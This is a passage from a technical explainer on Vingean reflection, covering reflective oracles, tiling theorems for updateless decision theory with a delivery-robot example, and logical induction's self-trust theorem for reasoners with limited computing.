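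A second defence is that the oracle can be approximated. But Leike and colleagues' algorithm may later revise its answers, so an agent that has to decide today whether to hand over to a successor couldn't tell whether the algorithm's answer about that successor was final.

The algorithm also runs each program for only one more step at each stage, so if the successor needs a billion steps to reach its choice, running the algorithm doesn't reveal that choice until stage one billion. Predicting the choice this way requires the first agent to do all the successor's computation, which a weaker agent lacks the resources to do. If the first agent stops earlier, it needs a reason to rely on an unfinished calculation, and the existence of the algorithm is not such a reason.

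### An oracle with a time limit

A computable oracle would better answer the objection that reflective oracles are unrealistic. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles*, an online research post, sketches one that answers questions only about programs that finish within a time limit. These programs may consult the same oracle, so it must still handle self-reference.

Limiting each program separately doesn't work. Suppose a program simulates a very long calculation for n steps. If the calculation hasn't finished, the program asks the oracle what it would output if started with 2ⁿ instead of n. Starting from 10, the number of steps grows to 1,024 and then to a number with 309 digits. Writing down 2ⁿ takes only about n binary digits, so each program does little work for the size of its input and stays within its own limit. But the oracle has to be right about every program in the chain, so the first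 program gets the result of the whole calculation.

The post's solution is to set one limit at the start for the whole chain. Every program that the first one asks about must stay within it, as must any programs those ask about in turn. If any of them exceeds the limit, the oracle may return anything. These oracles would still be powerful. For example, a single query could determine whether any of a huge number of possible random strings would make a program accept its input. The post describes itself as very preliminary, and a commenter noted that its proof that such oracles exist wasn't rigorous, but expected it to work.

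Even if the proof can be completed, the time limit doesn't remove the defect. Suppose the limit is a million steps. The first agent can foresee what any successor that finishes within the limit will do, so it can approve that successor without understanding how it reasons. But the oracle guarantees nothing about a successor that needs a billion steps. Vingean reflection was meant to deal with this kind of successor, whose thinking goes beyond what the first agent can foresee.

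### What the idealisation leaves out

Researchers who use reflective oracles don't claim that the oracles are realistic. Fallenstein and colleagues say that no real agent is a perfect Bayesian reasoner, but they defend assuming one as a first approximation that makes the mathematics manageable. They point out that much of statistics, economics and computer science relies on this assumption.

Wyeth gives a more specific reason for studying agents with unlimited computing power, which is that some difficulties of being part of the world have little to do with computing limits. His examples include a robot that cleans up after a nuclear disaster. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its future actions but doesn't predict them, so even with unlimited computing power it would never learn to avoid these rooms. It would keep going back in, each time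 planning to behave properly. An agent that also predicts its own actions can learn from experience that its plans fail there.

Whether an idealisation is acceptable depends on the question being studied. Assuming unlimited computing power leaves the robot's problem in place, but it largely removes the problem of trusting a successor without predicting its actions, because the trustor can predict them. Wyeth himself no longer believes that the theory of AIXI can directly address limited computing, and he expects researchers to have to move beyond reflective oracles eventually.

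The idealisation can still serve as a test. If an agent with an oracle still wants to modify its successor, something other than an inability to foresee the successor's actions must be the cause, perhaps the agent's decision theory. The agents in the 2015 paper use causal decision theory, and an oracle wouldn't stop them from wanting to rewrite themselves before facing Newcomb's problem. A tiling theorem for these agents would have to exclude such problems.

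A positive theorem would also be informative, because it would show that an agent can represent itself and its successors correctly, compare the available modifications and consistently decide to make none of them. This was not obvious when Bayesian agents couldn't represent themselves at all. But it would show this only for agents that can foresee each other's choices.

### The missing theorem

Nobody appears to have published a tiling theorem for agents with reflective oracles. Demski described what such a theorem would fail to show if somebody proved it. The theorems that he and his colleagues published a few months later are about updateless decision theory (UDT) and don't use reflective oracles, but he and his colleagues found a similar weakness in their theorem for an agent that chooses its whole policy in one calculation. The 2025 paper by Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues is about learning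 in games. According to its announcement, *New Paper on Reflective Oracles & Grain of Truth Problem*, it mostly expands on definitions and algorithms that earlier work had left implicit.

The closest attempt may be a self-trust theorem in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*. It concerns an agent much like Self-AIXI, which plans only one action ahead and uses a reflective oracle to predict its observations and its own later actions.

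Such an agent can lack trust in itself even with an oracle. Wyeth illustrates this with an agent that wants to get from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could choose to sink. Suppose crossing is worth 10, staying 6 and drowning 0. If the agent thinks it is only 50% likely to swim, jumping in is worth 5, so it stays and never finds out that it would have swum. It can use the oracle to find out what any given program would do in the water, but it is unsure which program describes its own behaviour. In the handover, the first agent didn't have this uncertainty because it had its successor's source code.

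The theorem was meant to show how much self-trust is enough. It assumes that the environment is deterministic and that the agent is nearly certain of a particular hypothesis. This hypothesis correctly describes the environment and predicts that the agent will keep following its own decision rule. The agent's results should then be close to the best possible, and a high enough degree of certainty should bring them within any given small margin of the best.

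Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken. The proof needs the agent to value every action roughly correctly, but the agent may undervalue actions that it wouldn't normally take, much as the swimmer undervalues jumping in. He thinks a special kind of oracle might repair the argument, but doubts that the theorem is true as stated. Even a repaired version would not be a tiling theorem, because it is about how well the agent performs, not whether it would choose to modify itself. It also assumes that the agent trusts its later self, which a theory of Vingean reflection has to justify.

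## Can an agent trust choices it has not yet worked out?

An agent without an oracle has to decide whether to trust its later choices before it knows what they are. If it acts only on proofs, it runs into the Löbian obstacle. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong noticed that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to agents that reason with probabilities, so expected-utility maximisers might be able to trust successors that reason as they do.

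Löb's theorem fails when "T proves φ" is replaced with "the agent gives φ a probability of at least 0.9". If the theorem still held, an agent certain of "if I give φ at least 0.9, then φ" would also have to be certain of φ. Let φ be the statement that 0 = 1. A sensible agent gives φ a probability of 0 and is certain that this probability is below 0.9. It is therefore certain of the if-then statement, because an if-then statement with a false condition counts as true. But it is also certain that 0 = 1 is false.

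PA can't reason this way, because to show that it never proves 0 = 1 it would have to prove its own consistency. The usual proof of Löb's theorem also relies on a formal system being able to prove that it has proved something. An agent with reflective probabilities knows its own probabilities only to within a margin, which can be as small as you like, and the proof works only if that margin is zero.

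The forum post *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* says that agents that reason with probabilities face no Löbian obstacle to trusting themselves, but can no longer directly use the arguments from Löb's theorem that help agents that act on proofs to cooperate. An argument of this kind led such agents to all continue in the game of continue, quit or explode.

Armstrong had removed an obstacle to trust but had not shown that trust would follow. An older argument, which the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) traces back at least to Schmidhuber and Omohundro, gives expected-utility maximisers a reason not to change their utility functions, since a future self with a different function would do worse by the current one. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) turned the argument into a theorem, but the theorem applies only if the agent can predict how each modification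 will affect its future policy. A theory of Vingean reflection can't assume that the agent can make such predictions.

*Understanding Trust*, the March 2025 paper by Demski and colleagues, contains what they believe are the first published tiling theorems for updateless decision theory (UDT). They call these preliminary results mathematical sketches. Such theorems were also the goal of a training project that Demski had advertised in *seeking collaborators*.

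### Choosing from the prior

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. Under most decision theories, an agent updates its beliefs on what it has seen and then takes the best action. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it saw anything.

The standard illustration is called counterfactual mugging. Omega, the perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. Once the coin has landed heads, an agent that updates sees only a loss of $10 and refuses. Before the toss, however, being the kind of agent that pays is worth

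> ½ · $100 − ½ · $10 = $45.

The updating agent would therefore rewrite itself before the toss if it could, so its way of deciding doesn't tile. The UDT agent pays without having to rewrite itself. The same difference arises with threats. An agent that updates can't credibly threaten costly retaliation, because it will have no reason to retaliate once the threat has failed.

Dai's original version, now called UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time. Let π\* be the agent's own policy and o an observation. The rule is

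> π\*(o) = the action a that maximises E(u | π\*(o) = a),

where the agent calculates the expected utility from its prior. It considers each action in turn and estimates how well things would go if this were its response to o. (The rule refers to the policy it defines, which a program can do by quining.)

This version has trouble coordinating with itself. Suppose an experimenter asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, then tells it that this is the second try and asks it to choose again. The agent knows throughout that it gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times and nothing otherwise.

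Suppose the agent assigns probability g to pressing green on the other try, and its present choice doesn't affect g. Green is then worth 10g dollars and red 5(1 − g). If g is 0.2, green is worth $2 and red $4, so the agent presses red. It does this on both tries and gets $5, when pressing green both times would have earned $10. It would press green only if g were above ⅓. The problem arises because the agent knows which try it is on. If both tries looked the same to it, one choice would settle both, and it would choose green.

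In 2010 Dai fixed this with UDT 1.1, which compares whole policies:

> π\* = the policy π that maximises E(u | π\* = π)

There are four policies for the two tries. Pressing green twice is worth $10, pressing red twice is worth $5, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing, so the agent presses green both times.

### Actions that rewrite the agent

Demski and colleagues study whether these agents would modify themselves by marking some actions as self-modifying. Each of these actions forces the agent to give particular responses to particular observations. For example, a robot might use a soldering iron to rewire itself so that it will press green on the second try.

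Every self-modifying action m has an imitation, m̂, that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unmodified. For example, a robot might wave a soldering iron about without changing its own circuits. Any policy that includes self-modification can therefore be converted into one that doesn't, by replacing each self-modifying action with its imitation and writing into the policy the responses that the modification would have forced. Demski and colleagues call the result the effective policy. They have to assume that the conversion always ends in a single, well-defined policy, which rules out cases where modifications undo each other in a loop.

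In the model, modifications always work, and each forces a fixed list of responses. The model therefore covers an agent that overrides its later choices with choices it makes now, as if Deep Blue's programmers replaced the machine's moves with their own. It doesn't cover upgrades like faster chips, because the programmers would install those without knowing which moves would change.

The theorems also need what Demski and colleagues call a fairness assumption. Without one, the environment could punish agents for not modifying themselves, and no tiling theorem would hold. The idea comes from Yudkowsky, who calls a decision problem fair if success depends only on the agent's rationality. A problem that punishes agents for walking east is fair, since they can walk somewhere else, but one that punishes them for being written in C++ instead of Python is unfair. *Self-Modification of Policy and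 Utility Function in Rational Agents* contains a similar condition, under which neither the agent's beliefs about its environment nor its utilities depend on its modifications.

Demski and colleagues begin with Policy Fairness, which means that two policies with the same effective policy are equally good:

> If eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E(u | π\* = π₁) = E(u | π\* = π₂).

### One calculation for the whole policy

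By Theorem 1, a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification if Policy Fairness holds. For any such policy, the agent could instead adopt the corresponding effective policy, which produces the same external behavior without self-modification. Policy Fairness makes the two equally good, so the agent gains nothing by modifying itself, although it may be indifferent. In the button experiment, the agent gets $10 whether it presses green twice or presses green once and rewires itself to press green again.

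Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying. The agent fixes all its actions in one calculation, so it never has to trust a separate decision. Repeating the calculation at each decision wouldn't help, because the agent still wouldn't be reasoning about its other selves in any significant way. UDT 1.1 is also unrealistic for powerful agents, which have to do some new thinking in new situations.

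UDT 1.0 looks more promising because it considers each response separately and may be uncertain about the others. But it can also have a good reason to modify itself. In the button experiment, suppose it could press green on the first try and rewire itself to press green on the second. This would be worth $10, while red is worth $4, so it would choose to rewire itself.

### Assuming that the choices fit together

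Theorem 2 excludes such cases with an assumption called Policy Coordination. If another policy π is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy π₀, then each action in π must also look at least as good by itself:

> If E(u | π\* = π) ≥ E(u | π\* = π₀), then E(u | π\*(o) = π(o)) ≥ E(u | π\*(o) = π₀(o)) for every o.

The button experiment violates this. Pressing green twice is better than pressing red twice, but if an agent expects to press red on the other try, a single press of green looks worse to it than red.

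Suppose Policy Coordination does hold, and a UDT 1.0 agent strictly prefers some self-modifying action m at observation o. Policy Fairness implies that the agent's effective policy is as good as its actual one. Policy Coordination then implies that the effective policy's action at o looks at least as good as m. But that action doesn't modify the agent, so the agent doesn't strictly prefer m, which is a contradiction. So under both assumptions, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

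This proof derives trust almost directly from the assumption. Demski and colleagues object that the agent trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good", and that nothing about how it decides supports the belief. They wanted a version in which the agent reasons about how it will choose. Some assumption about coordination is unavoidable, though, since UDT 1.0 goes wrong without one.

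### Trusting the rule

Theorem 3 is their attempt. A delivery robot can serve as an example. At observation o it chooses between the ring road and the city centre. At a junction later on, observation o′, it chooses between left and right. By the robot's present estimates, the four combinations are worth:

| | Left at the junction | Right at the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 6 | 5 |
| City centre | 2 | 4 |

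V(a, b) is the value of doing a at o and b at o′, so V(ring road, left) = 6. The robot also has self-modifying actions at o, such as taking the ring road while programming itself to turn left at o′. Below, a stands for an ordinary action at o that doesn't modify the robot.

**Limited Self-Modification.** Each self-modifying action m forces exactly one response b, at an observation o′ other than the present one, and b is not itself self-modifying:

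> m forces only (o′, b), where o′ ≠ o.

The robot can hard-code a left turn at one junction, but it can't rewrite how it chooses turns in general or start a chain of further modifications.

**Fine-Grained Fairness.** Modifying itself is worth exactly as much as pretending to and then giving the forced response anyway:

> E(u | π\*(o) = m) = V(m̂, b)

Wiring in the left turn on the ring road is therefore worth 6. The wiring has no cost or benefit of its own.

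The other three assumptions use two descriptions of the later action. The robot can understand both without knowing which turn either of them picks out:

> J = "the later action in the best pair", the b that maximises V(a, b) when a is also chosen as well as possible
>
> R = "the later action my rule selects", the b that maximises E(u | π\*(o′) = b)

UDT 1.0 uses R, because it considers each response separately.

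**Faith in Joint Argmax.** Argmax is the mathematical term for the option that maximises some quantity. The assumption is that choosing well now, and leaving the later action to the description J, is worth at least as much as the best particular pair:

> maxₐ E(u | π\*(o) = a and π\*(o′) = J) ≥ the highest V(a, b)

For the robot, taking the ring road and then "the later turn in the best pair" must be worth at least 6.

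**Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that the later action that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair:

> p(R = J) = 1

This can fail for the robot. If it thinks it will take the ring road with probability r, and the later turn is no evidence about which road it took, a left turn has an expected value of 6r + 2(1 − r) and a right turn 5r + 4(1 − r). Left looks better only if r is above ⅔. If r is lower, the robot would turn right, which suits the city centre.

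**Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that it will follow its rule:

> p(π\*(o′) = R) = 1

Demski and colleagues stress that the robot is assumed to know the rule only in the abstract. It knows that it will do whatever maximises expected utility at the junction, but it isn't assumed to know that this action is a left turn.

The proof connects the value of a self-modifying action m to the value of the best ordinary action:

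1. By the two assumptions about modifications, m is worth V(m̂, b).
2. The imitation m̂ is one of the ordinary actions available now, so V(m̂, b) is no more than the value of the best ordinary action combined with b.
3. This is no more than the value of the best pair, in which the later action may also differ from b.
4. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best ordinary action combined with "whatever J picks out".
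5. By Action Coordination, R can replace J without changing the value.
6. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent will follow R anyway, so adding this condition makes no difference. What remains is the value of the best ordinary action with the later choice left open.

So m is worth no more than the best ordinary action. Suppose, for example, that m sends the robot through the city centre with a right turn wired in, which is worth 4. A right turn with the better road is worth 5, and the best pair of road and turn is worth 6. By steps 4 to 6, taking the ring road without rewiring is worth at least 6.

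Steps 1 to 3 of the proof compare particular actions. From step 4 onwards, the proof refers to the later action only by a description, and this is where the agent trusts its later self. Its reasoning changes from "I will turn left, and left is good" to "I will do whatever my rule selects, and that is good enough".

An appendix to the paper gives an earlier version of the theorem with a stronger coordination assumption. It assumes that when the agent learns one of its own actions, this never changes which response it considers best elsewhere. The robot would violate this assumption whatever the value of r, because the best turn depends on the road. Demski and colleagues consider the main version an improvement.

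### Knowing how good an unknown choice will be

Suppose that the robot is about to take the ring road and thinks it equally likely that its rule will select left or right at the junction. By its present estimates, leaving the choice open is worth

> ½ · 6 + ½ · 5 = 5.5.

Hardwiring the left turn is worth 6, so the robot prefers to do that. It would leave its later self free to choose only if it valued "whatever my rule selects" at 6 or more. Faith in Joint Argmax guarantees that it does, and without it the proof stops at step 4.

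The assumption requires more than knowing that an argmax always picks the best option. The robot also has to value the unknown choice at least as highly as the best of the known ones. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They call the assumption "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". The agent doesn't have to know its future actions, but it has to estimate their value as accurately as if it did, or overestimate it.

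When Deep Blue's programmers estimated how well the machine would do, they could allow for the chance that it would miss the best move. Under Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent can't make a similar allowance if that would put its estimate below the best pair's value.

The assumptions allow even less uncertainty than this if the agent's probabilities obey the ordinary laws of probability. Such an agent is certain that it will follow its rule, so the value of leaving the choice open is the average value of the possible actions, weighted by their probabilities. For the robot on the ring road, this is an average of 6 and 5, which reaches 6 only if the probability of turning left is 100%. With any number of actions, once the agent supposes that it takes the best present action, it must be certain that its later action will be one of the best available. It can be unsure only about which of several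 equally good actions it will take.

An agent with consistent probabilities therefore satisfies Theorem 3 only if it knows its later action, except when actions tie in value. Alexei, who had already made every calculation, was in the same position. Theorem 3 still has the form the Vingean principle requires, since none of its assumptions specifies the later action. But an agent could be uncertain about a choice between actions of unequal value only by violating the ordinary laws of probability, as one might expect if it hasn't finished its calculations.

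Demski and colleagues point out a related weakness. The descriptions J and R contain expected values, so the agent needs expectations about its own expectations. Reflective probabilities can handle this self-reference, but no agent can compute them. Demski and colleagues trace both weaknesses to computational uncertainty and believe a realistic tiling theorem has to deal with it directly.

They also admit that Limited Self-Modification is obviously severe. They expect that others can weaken it a good deal, but they think some limits will remain for agents that learn from experience. If a modification changes infinitely many later responses, the agent can't observe all the consequences in a finite time, so it can't learn how good the modification was.

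### Any action might disrupt the agent

The 2025 theorems assume that self-modifying actions are a separate class and always have their intended effect. In practice, self-modification can fail, as when a robot rewiring itself solders the wrong contact. Ordinary actions can also modify the agent, as when a robot drives through a puddle and shorts a circuit it depends on.

Demski's next paper on the subject, *Communication & Trust*, written for the ILIAD conference in 2025, drops the special class. The agent instead assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation, so it can no longer protect its later choices just by avoiding the soldering iron. Demski considers the paper an incremental improvement.

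The communication in the title is between instances of the same UDT agent. In notes posted as abramdemski (2025), Demski credits the idea to Scott Garrabrant, who became interested after hearing a talk about the tiling theorems. Demski's first informal proof was wrong, and he discarded several drafts of a formal version.

The red and green buttons show why communication might help. Suppose the agent could leave a note recording which button it pressed on its first try. If it had pressed green, green would be worth $10 on the second try and red nothing. If it had pressed red, red would be worth $5 and green nothing. An agent that expected its later self to read the note could safely press green first. At least in this case, it would no longer need to assume that its separate choices would match.

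### Letting the gap shrink

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an undated web paper, tries to weaken Faith in Joint Argmax. It cites *Communication & Trust*, so it is the more recent paper. It lists no author or venue and shows no sign of having been reviewed.

The paper allows the agent to undervalue its unknown later choice by up to some amount ε:

> maxₐ E(u | π\*(o) = a and π\*(o′) = J) ≥ the highest V(a, b) − ε

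The rest of the proof of Theorem 3 is unchanged. The proof uses Faith in Joint Argmax only once, and the later steps are exact, so they don't magnify the error. The agent therefore prefers a self-modification by at most ε. The robot that values its open choice at 5.5 has an ε of 0.5, and it estimates that it would gain exactly that much by wiring in the left turn.

A fixed gap would still give the agent a permanent reason to modify itself, so the paper adds learning. The agent faces the same decision repeatedly and uses a method that Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer described in 2023 for agents with limited computing power. It considers many hypotheses, each pairing a recommended choice with a predicted reward. If testing confirms a prediction on average, the agent must eventually expect at least the predicted reward from its own choices, and its actual rewards must keep up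 with its expectations.

In each round, the gap is the value of the best pair of actions minus the value of the pair the agent chose. The paper argues that the average gap tends to zero, but this doesn't mean that the gap in each round does. If the gap were 1 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and zero otherwise, there would be 100 bad rounds in the first 10,000 and the average would be 0.01. But the bad rounds would never stop, and in each of them the agent might still want to modify itself. The paper shows that bad choices become rare, but only when the best value exceeds the next best by at least some fixed positive amount.

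The agent can also be mistaken about Action Coordination and about which action its rule selects, so the paper adds an error term for each. Its main argument uses several more premises to show that these errors shrink too. One is that a single present action is best whatever the agent does later. The robot's table satisfies this, since the ring road beats the city centre with either turn. Another is that the agent's choice at one observation doesn't affect the probabilities of its choices at the other. The paper later replaces these two premises with a weaker one that the agent can check, but the agent may then settle for a policy that isn't the best overall.

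A third premise is harder to accept. It is that the action with the highest true value at o is one that doesn't modify the agent, which is very close to what a tiling theorem is supposed to establish. Given this premise, the argument mainly shows that the agent's estimates will come to reflect a fact the paper has assumed.

The proofs also have problems. Some steps depend on extra consistency conditions for the agent's beliefs. The paper takes these from Demski and colleagues, who only conjecture that some version of them would be enough. The paper also claims that its condition on learning is both necessary and sufficient for the result. But part of the proof of necessity assumes that the agent keeps choosing, in a fixed share of rounds, a pair of actions it has misjudged. If it chose that pair more and more rarely, the errors could disappear from the average even though the condition failed.

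Another theorem in *Tiling Without Omniscience* avoids the third premise by making the agent explore. The agent commits to trying every pair of ordinary actions infinitely often, and the share of rounds it spends exploring falls towards zero. It never has to try an irreversible modification, because under Fine-Grained Fairness, wiring in a left turn is worth the same as pretending to wire it in and then turning left. The robot can therefore learn the value of the modification from an ordinary trip. Eventually it learns which pair is best, and no modification can be worth more than that pair.

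This method works for a robot that makes the same delivery thousands of times under stable conditions. The paper concedes that an agent with only one decision can't use it. The method would also be unsafe if one of the actions the agent had to try might destroy it. Because the agent's trust would come from having tried all the alternatives, the agent would have little basis for trusting a successor whose options nobody had tried yet.

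In the learning argument, the agent also picks the best pair of actions for a round from a single table of estimates and carries it out, so it has no later calculation to trust. Demski and colleagues made the same complaint about UDT 1.1. The paper acknowledges that its results require the agent and its successor to share one set of estimates. If the successor formed its own estimates, the proof would have to compare two sets, and the paper leaves this open.

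## Can a reasoner with limited computing trust its own later beliefs?

An agent that postpones a choice expects to know more later, even if it observes nothing new and only has more time to calculate. To trust its later choices, it therefore needs some reason to trust its later beliefs.

Someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd decimal digit of π can sensibly assign a 10% probability to its being a 7, and the same probability to each of the other nine digits. Yet the definition of π already settles the answer, and a computer can find it in a moment. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contrasts this computational uncertainty with uncertainty about an unseen coin toss, which no amount of thinking can remove.

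Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this 10%. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If φ is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, and a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation. The probability of φ must therefore be either 1 or 0.

### A bookmaker who has done the calculation

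The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability uses bets. Suppose a reasoner gives each of the ten possible digits a probability of 12%, and so will pay 12 cents for a ticket worth $1 if that digit is correct. A bookmaker sells the reasoner all ten tickets for $1.20. Exactly one ticket wins, so the reasoner loses 20 cents whatever the digit is. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and they argue that rational probabilities never allow one.

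At 10% each, the ten tickets cost $1 and the trick fails. But suppose the bookmaker has calculated the digit and found a 3. The bookmaker sells only the nine losing tickets, collects 90 cents and pays out nothing. This loss is also guaranteed, since it follows from arithmetic, even though the reasoner's 10% was sensible. The philosopher Ellery Eells observed in 1990 that a bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks. A reasoner would have to be logically omniscient to be safe from every Dutch book.

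Demski and colleagues point out that the Dutch book argument tacitly assumes a bookmaker who knows exactly as much as the reasoner. A bookmaker who has peeked at a coin can also make money, but that isn't the reasoner's fault. It is harder to say who knows what when the bets are about calculations, because some consequences of a reasoner's beliefs take one step to work out and others take a billion years. Logical induction therefore requires only that Dutch books be hard to find, not that none exist.

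### Prices on mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market that opens once a day. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. If the price of φ on day n is 10 cents, the reasoner gives φ a probability of 10% that day and will buy or sell shares at that price. A slow theorem prover adds to a list of proven statements. On day n, the list might contain everything Peano arithmetic (PA) proves in at most n characters.

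A trader is a program that takes the day's number and all the prices so far and outputs what to buy and sell. It is efficiently computable if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Its holdings have a possible value for each way of labelling statements true or false that the list of proven statements doesn't yet rule out. The trader exploits the market if these possible values grow without limit but never fall below some fixed amount. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficiently computable trader can exploit.

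Because of the limit on losses, a trader that keeps risking more money doesn't count as exploiting the market, even if it makes a profit every time. For example, a trader might buy 10 shares when they are cheap and sell them at a profit, then do the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000. Before each sale, it has more money at risk than it did the time before.

For example, suppose the reasoner must price the statement "digit number 10ⁿ of π is a 7" on each day n. Calculating the digit seems to take far longer than any trader has. If the price stayed near 15 cents, a trader could keep selling shares and pay out a dollar on about a tenth of them. It would make about 5 cents per share, and it could limit its risk by waiting for old bets to settle before making new ones. The criterion rules this out, so the price must approach 10 cents. If the digits followed a pattern that a trader could find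 quickly, that trader would profit until the prices reflected it.

A logical inductor can also become confident in a theorem long before it has a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received a stream of unproved results from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After Hardy had verified enough of them, he had reason to believe the next one even if he could not prove it. Similarly, if a fast program generates an endless sequence of theorems, the probability that the inductor assigns to the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, however long the theorem's proof is.

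### How to find the prices

The prices have to withstand infinitely many traders, and they also depend on what those traders do. The algorithm deals with this by combining the traders into one:

1. It lists all the efficiently computable traders and, on day n, considers the first n.
2. It makes a version of each trader with a budget of $1, another with $2 and so on, and scales down any trade that could lose more than the budget.
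3. It adds all these versions together, giving the kth trader with a budget of b dollars a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ.
4. It searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars from the day's trades, whatever turns out to be true.

Such prices exist because of another fixed-point theorem, Brouwer's. Suppose an adjustment raises the price of every statement the combined trader would buy and lowers the price of every statement it would sell. By the theorem, some set of prices stays the same under this adjustment. At those prices the combined trader makes no trades, except perhaps to buy shares for the full $1 or give them away for nothing, which can't earn it anything. The algorithm tries one set of fractions after another until it finds one close enough to such prices.

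The combined trader never gains more than ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = $1 in total. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader would get a fixed share of that trader's unlimited gains, while the budgets would limit its losses from the others. Its total gain would then exceed $1, which is impossible, so no trader on the list can exploit the market.

The argument requires each trade to change smoothly as prices change. For example, suppose a statement is equivalent to "my price today is below 50 cents". A trader that bought whenever the price was below 50 cents and sold otherwise would trade at every price. If its trades have to change smoothly, there is a price at which it neither buys nor sells. Over time, the prices of such statements approach 50 cents.

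### Today's price and the later price

Today is day n, and the reasoner is thinking about what it will believe on some later day f(n). The function f can be almost anything, such as 2n or 10ⁿ, as long as f(n) is later than n and calculating it doesn't take too long. Write P(φ) for today's price of φ, P′(φ) for the later price, and E for the expectation based on today's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

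> P(φ) ≈ E(P′(φ)).

The theorem applies to an infinite sequence of statements, one for each day, that some program can write down quickly. The sign ≈ means that the difference between the two sides tends to zero as n grows.

A simple trade shows roughly why. Suppose φ costs 10 cents today, and a share that pays whatever φ's price is on the later day costs 15 cents. A trader buys φ, sells the other share and has 5 cents left over. On the later day it sells φ at that day's price and gives the proceeds to the buyer of the other share, so it keeps the 5 cents whatever the price is. If such opportunities kept recurring, the trader would exploit the market.

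In the digit example, if the later self has finished the calculation, its price for "the digit is a 7" will be close to $1 or close to 0. Today the reasoner gives these outcomes probabilities of 10% and 90%, so the later price it expects on average is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, which is today's price. If the later self has made no progress, its price will still be 10 cents, which again equals today's price. In both cases, the reasoner can't say today that it will, on average, come to think a 7 more likely, because if it could, it would think so already.

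The theorem can hold without the reasoner trusting its later beliefs. Suppose it expects its later self to calculate the digit correctly but then mix up 3 and 7. The later price of "the digit is a 7" will be $1 if the digit is a 3, and $0 otherwise. The chance of a 3 is 10%, so the expected later price is 10 cents, as the theorem requires, but the later belief will be worthless. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) make this point in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, using a reasoner that expects to work out whether a statement it considers 50% likely is true and then believe the opposite.

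### The self-trust theorem

To rule out such cases, today's belief has to follow the later one. In rough form, the self-trust theorem is

> P(φ | P′(φ) > p) ≳ p,

where ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that tends to zero". If the reasoner learns today that its later price for φ will be above p, its probability for φ should be at least about p. Today it gives a 7 only 10%. But if somebody could tell it that on the later day it will be more than 95% sure of a 7, it would at once become at least about 95% sure.

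The exact version has to avoid a paradox. Let φ be the statement "on the later day, the price of φ will be below 50 cents". If the reasoner learns that the later price will be 50 cents or more, it can conclude that φ is false. Its probability for φ should then be 0, although the rough formula demands at least ½. A reasoner that sees its later beliefs with perfect precision can outdo them, at least for statements like this. The theorem therefore replaces the sharp condition "P′(φ) > p" with a number w. It is 0 if the later price is p or less, rises steadily as the price goes above p, and reaches 1 at a price slightly higher than p. With t equal to 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false, the theorem is

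> E(t · w) ≳ p · E(w).

It follows from a stronger form of the theorem about expected later prices:

1. E(t · w) ≈ E(P′(φ) · w). The trade described above still works if its size depends on w, which the trader can calculate from the prices on the later day.
2. w is above 0 only when P′(φ) is above p, so P′(φ) · w is never less than p · w.
3. Therefore E(t · w) ≳ p · E(w).

The reasoner that expects to confuse 3 with 7 fails this test. Let p be 0.95. There is a 10% chance that its later price for a 7 will be $1, so E(w) is 0.1 and the right-hand side is 0.095. But whenever the price is $1, the digit is a 3, so the left-hand side is 0. A reasoner that expects to read the digit correctly passes, because its left-hand side is 0.1.

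### Trusting an answer that one doesn't have

Suppose somebody offers a prize of $1 for naming the digit. The reasoner can answer now, with a 10% chance of being right, or let its later self answer. It expects that its later self will be more than 95% sure of one of the ten digits and will name that digit. For every digit d, the reasoner now accepts that if its later self is more than 95% sure of d, then d is at least about 95% likely to be correct. Leaving the answer to its later self is therefore worth at least about 95 cents, even though the reasoner still gives each digit a 10% chance of being the one its later self will name.

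The Vingean principle requires this form of reasoning. The reasoner refers to its later belief only through a "for every" statement, without knowing in advance what that belief will be. With a reflective oracle, the reasoner would have looked up the digit today. Here the later self can work out things that the present one can't, as a more capable successor would.

Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this trust, since the reasoner works with probabilities. The reasoner comes to trust its later beliefs because any persistent mismatch between them and the truth would let some trader profit. A logical inductor comes to trust formal systems in a similar way. The greenhouse agent couldn't prove its own proof system consistent, but Garrabrant and colleagues show that if PA is consistent, a logical inductor based on PA becomes nearly certain that PA has no proof of a contradiction up to any length that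 a program can calculate, however quickly that length grows. It can learn the same about stronger consistent systems, such as ZFC if that is consistent. But it never becomes certain that PA is consistent, which would mean that no proof of any length leads to a contradiction.

### How long the wait is

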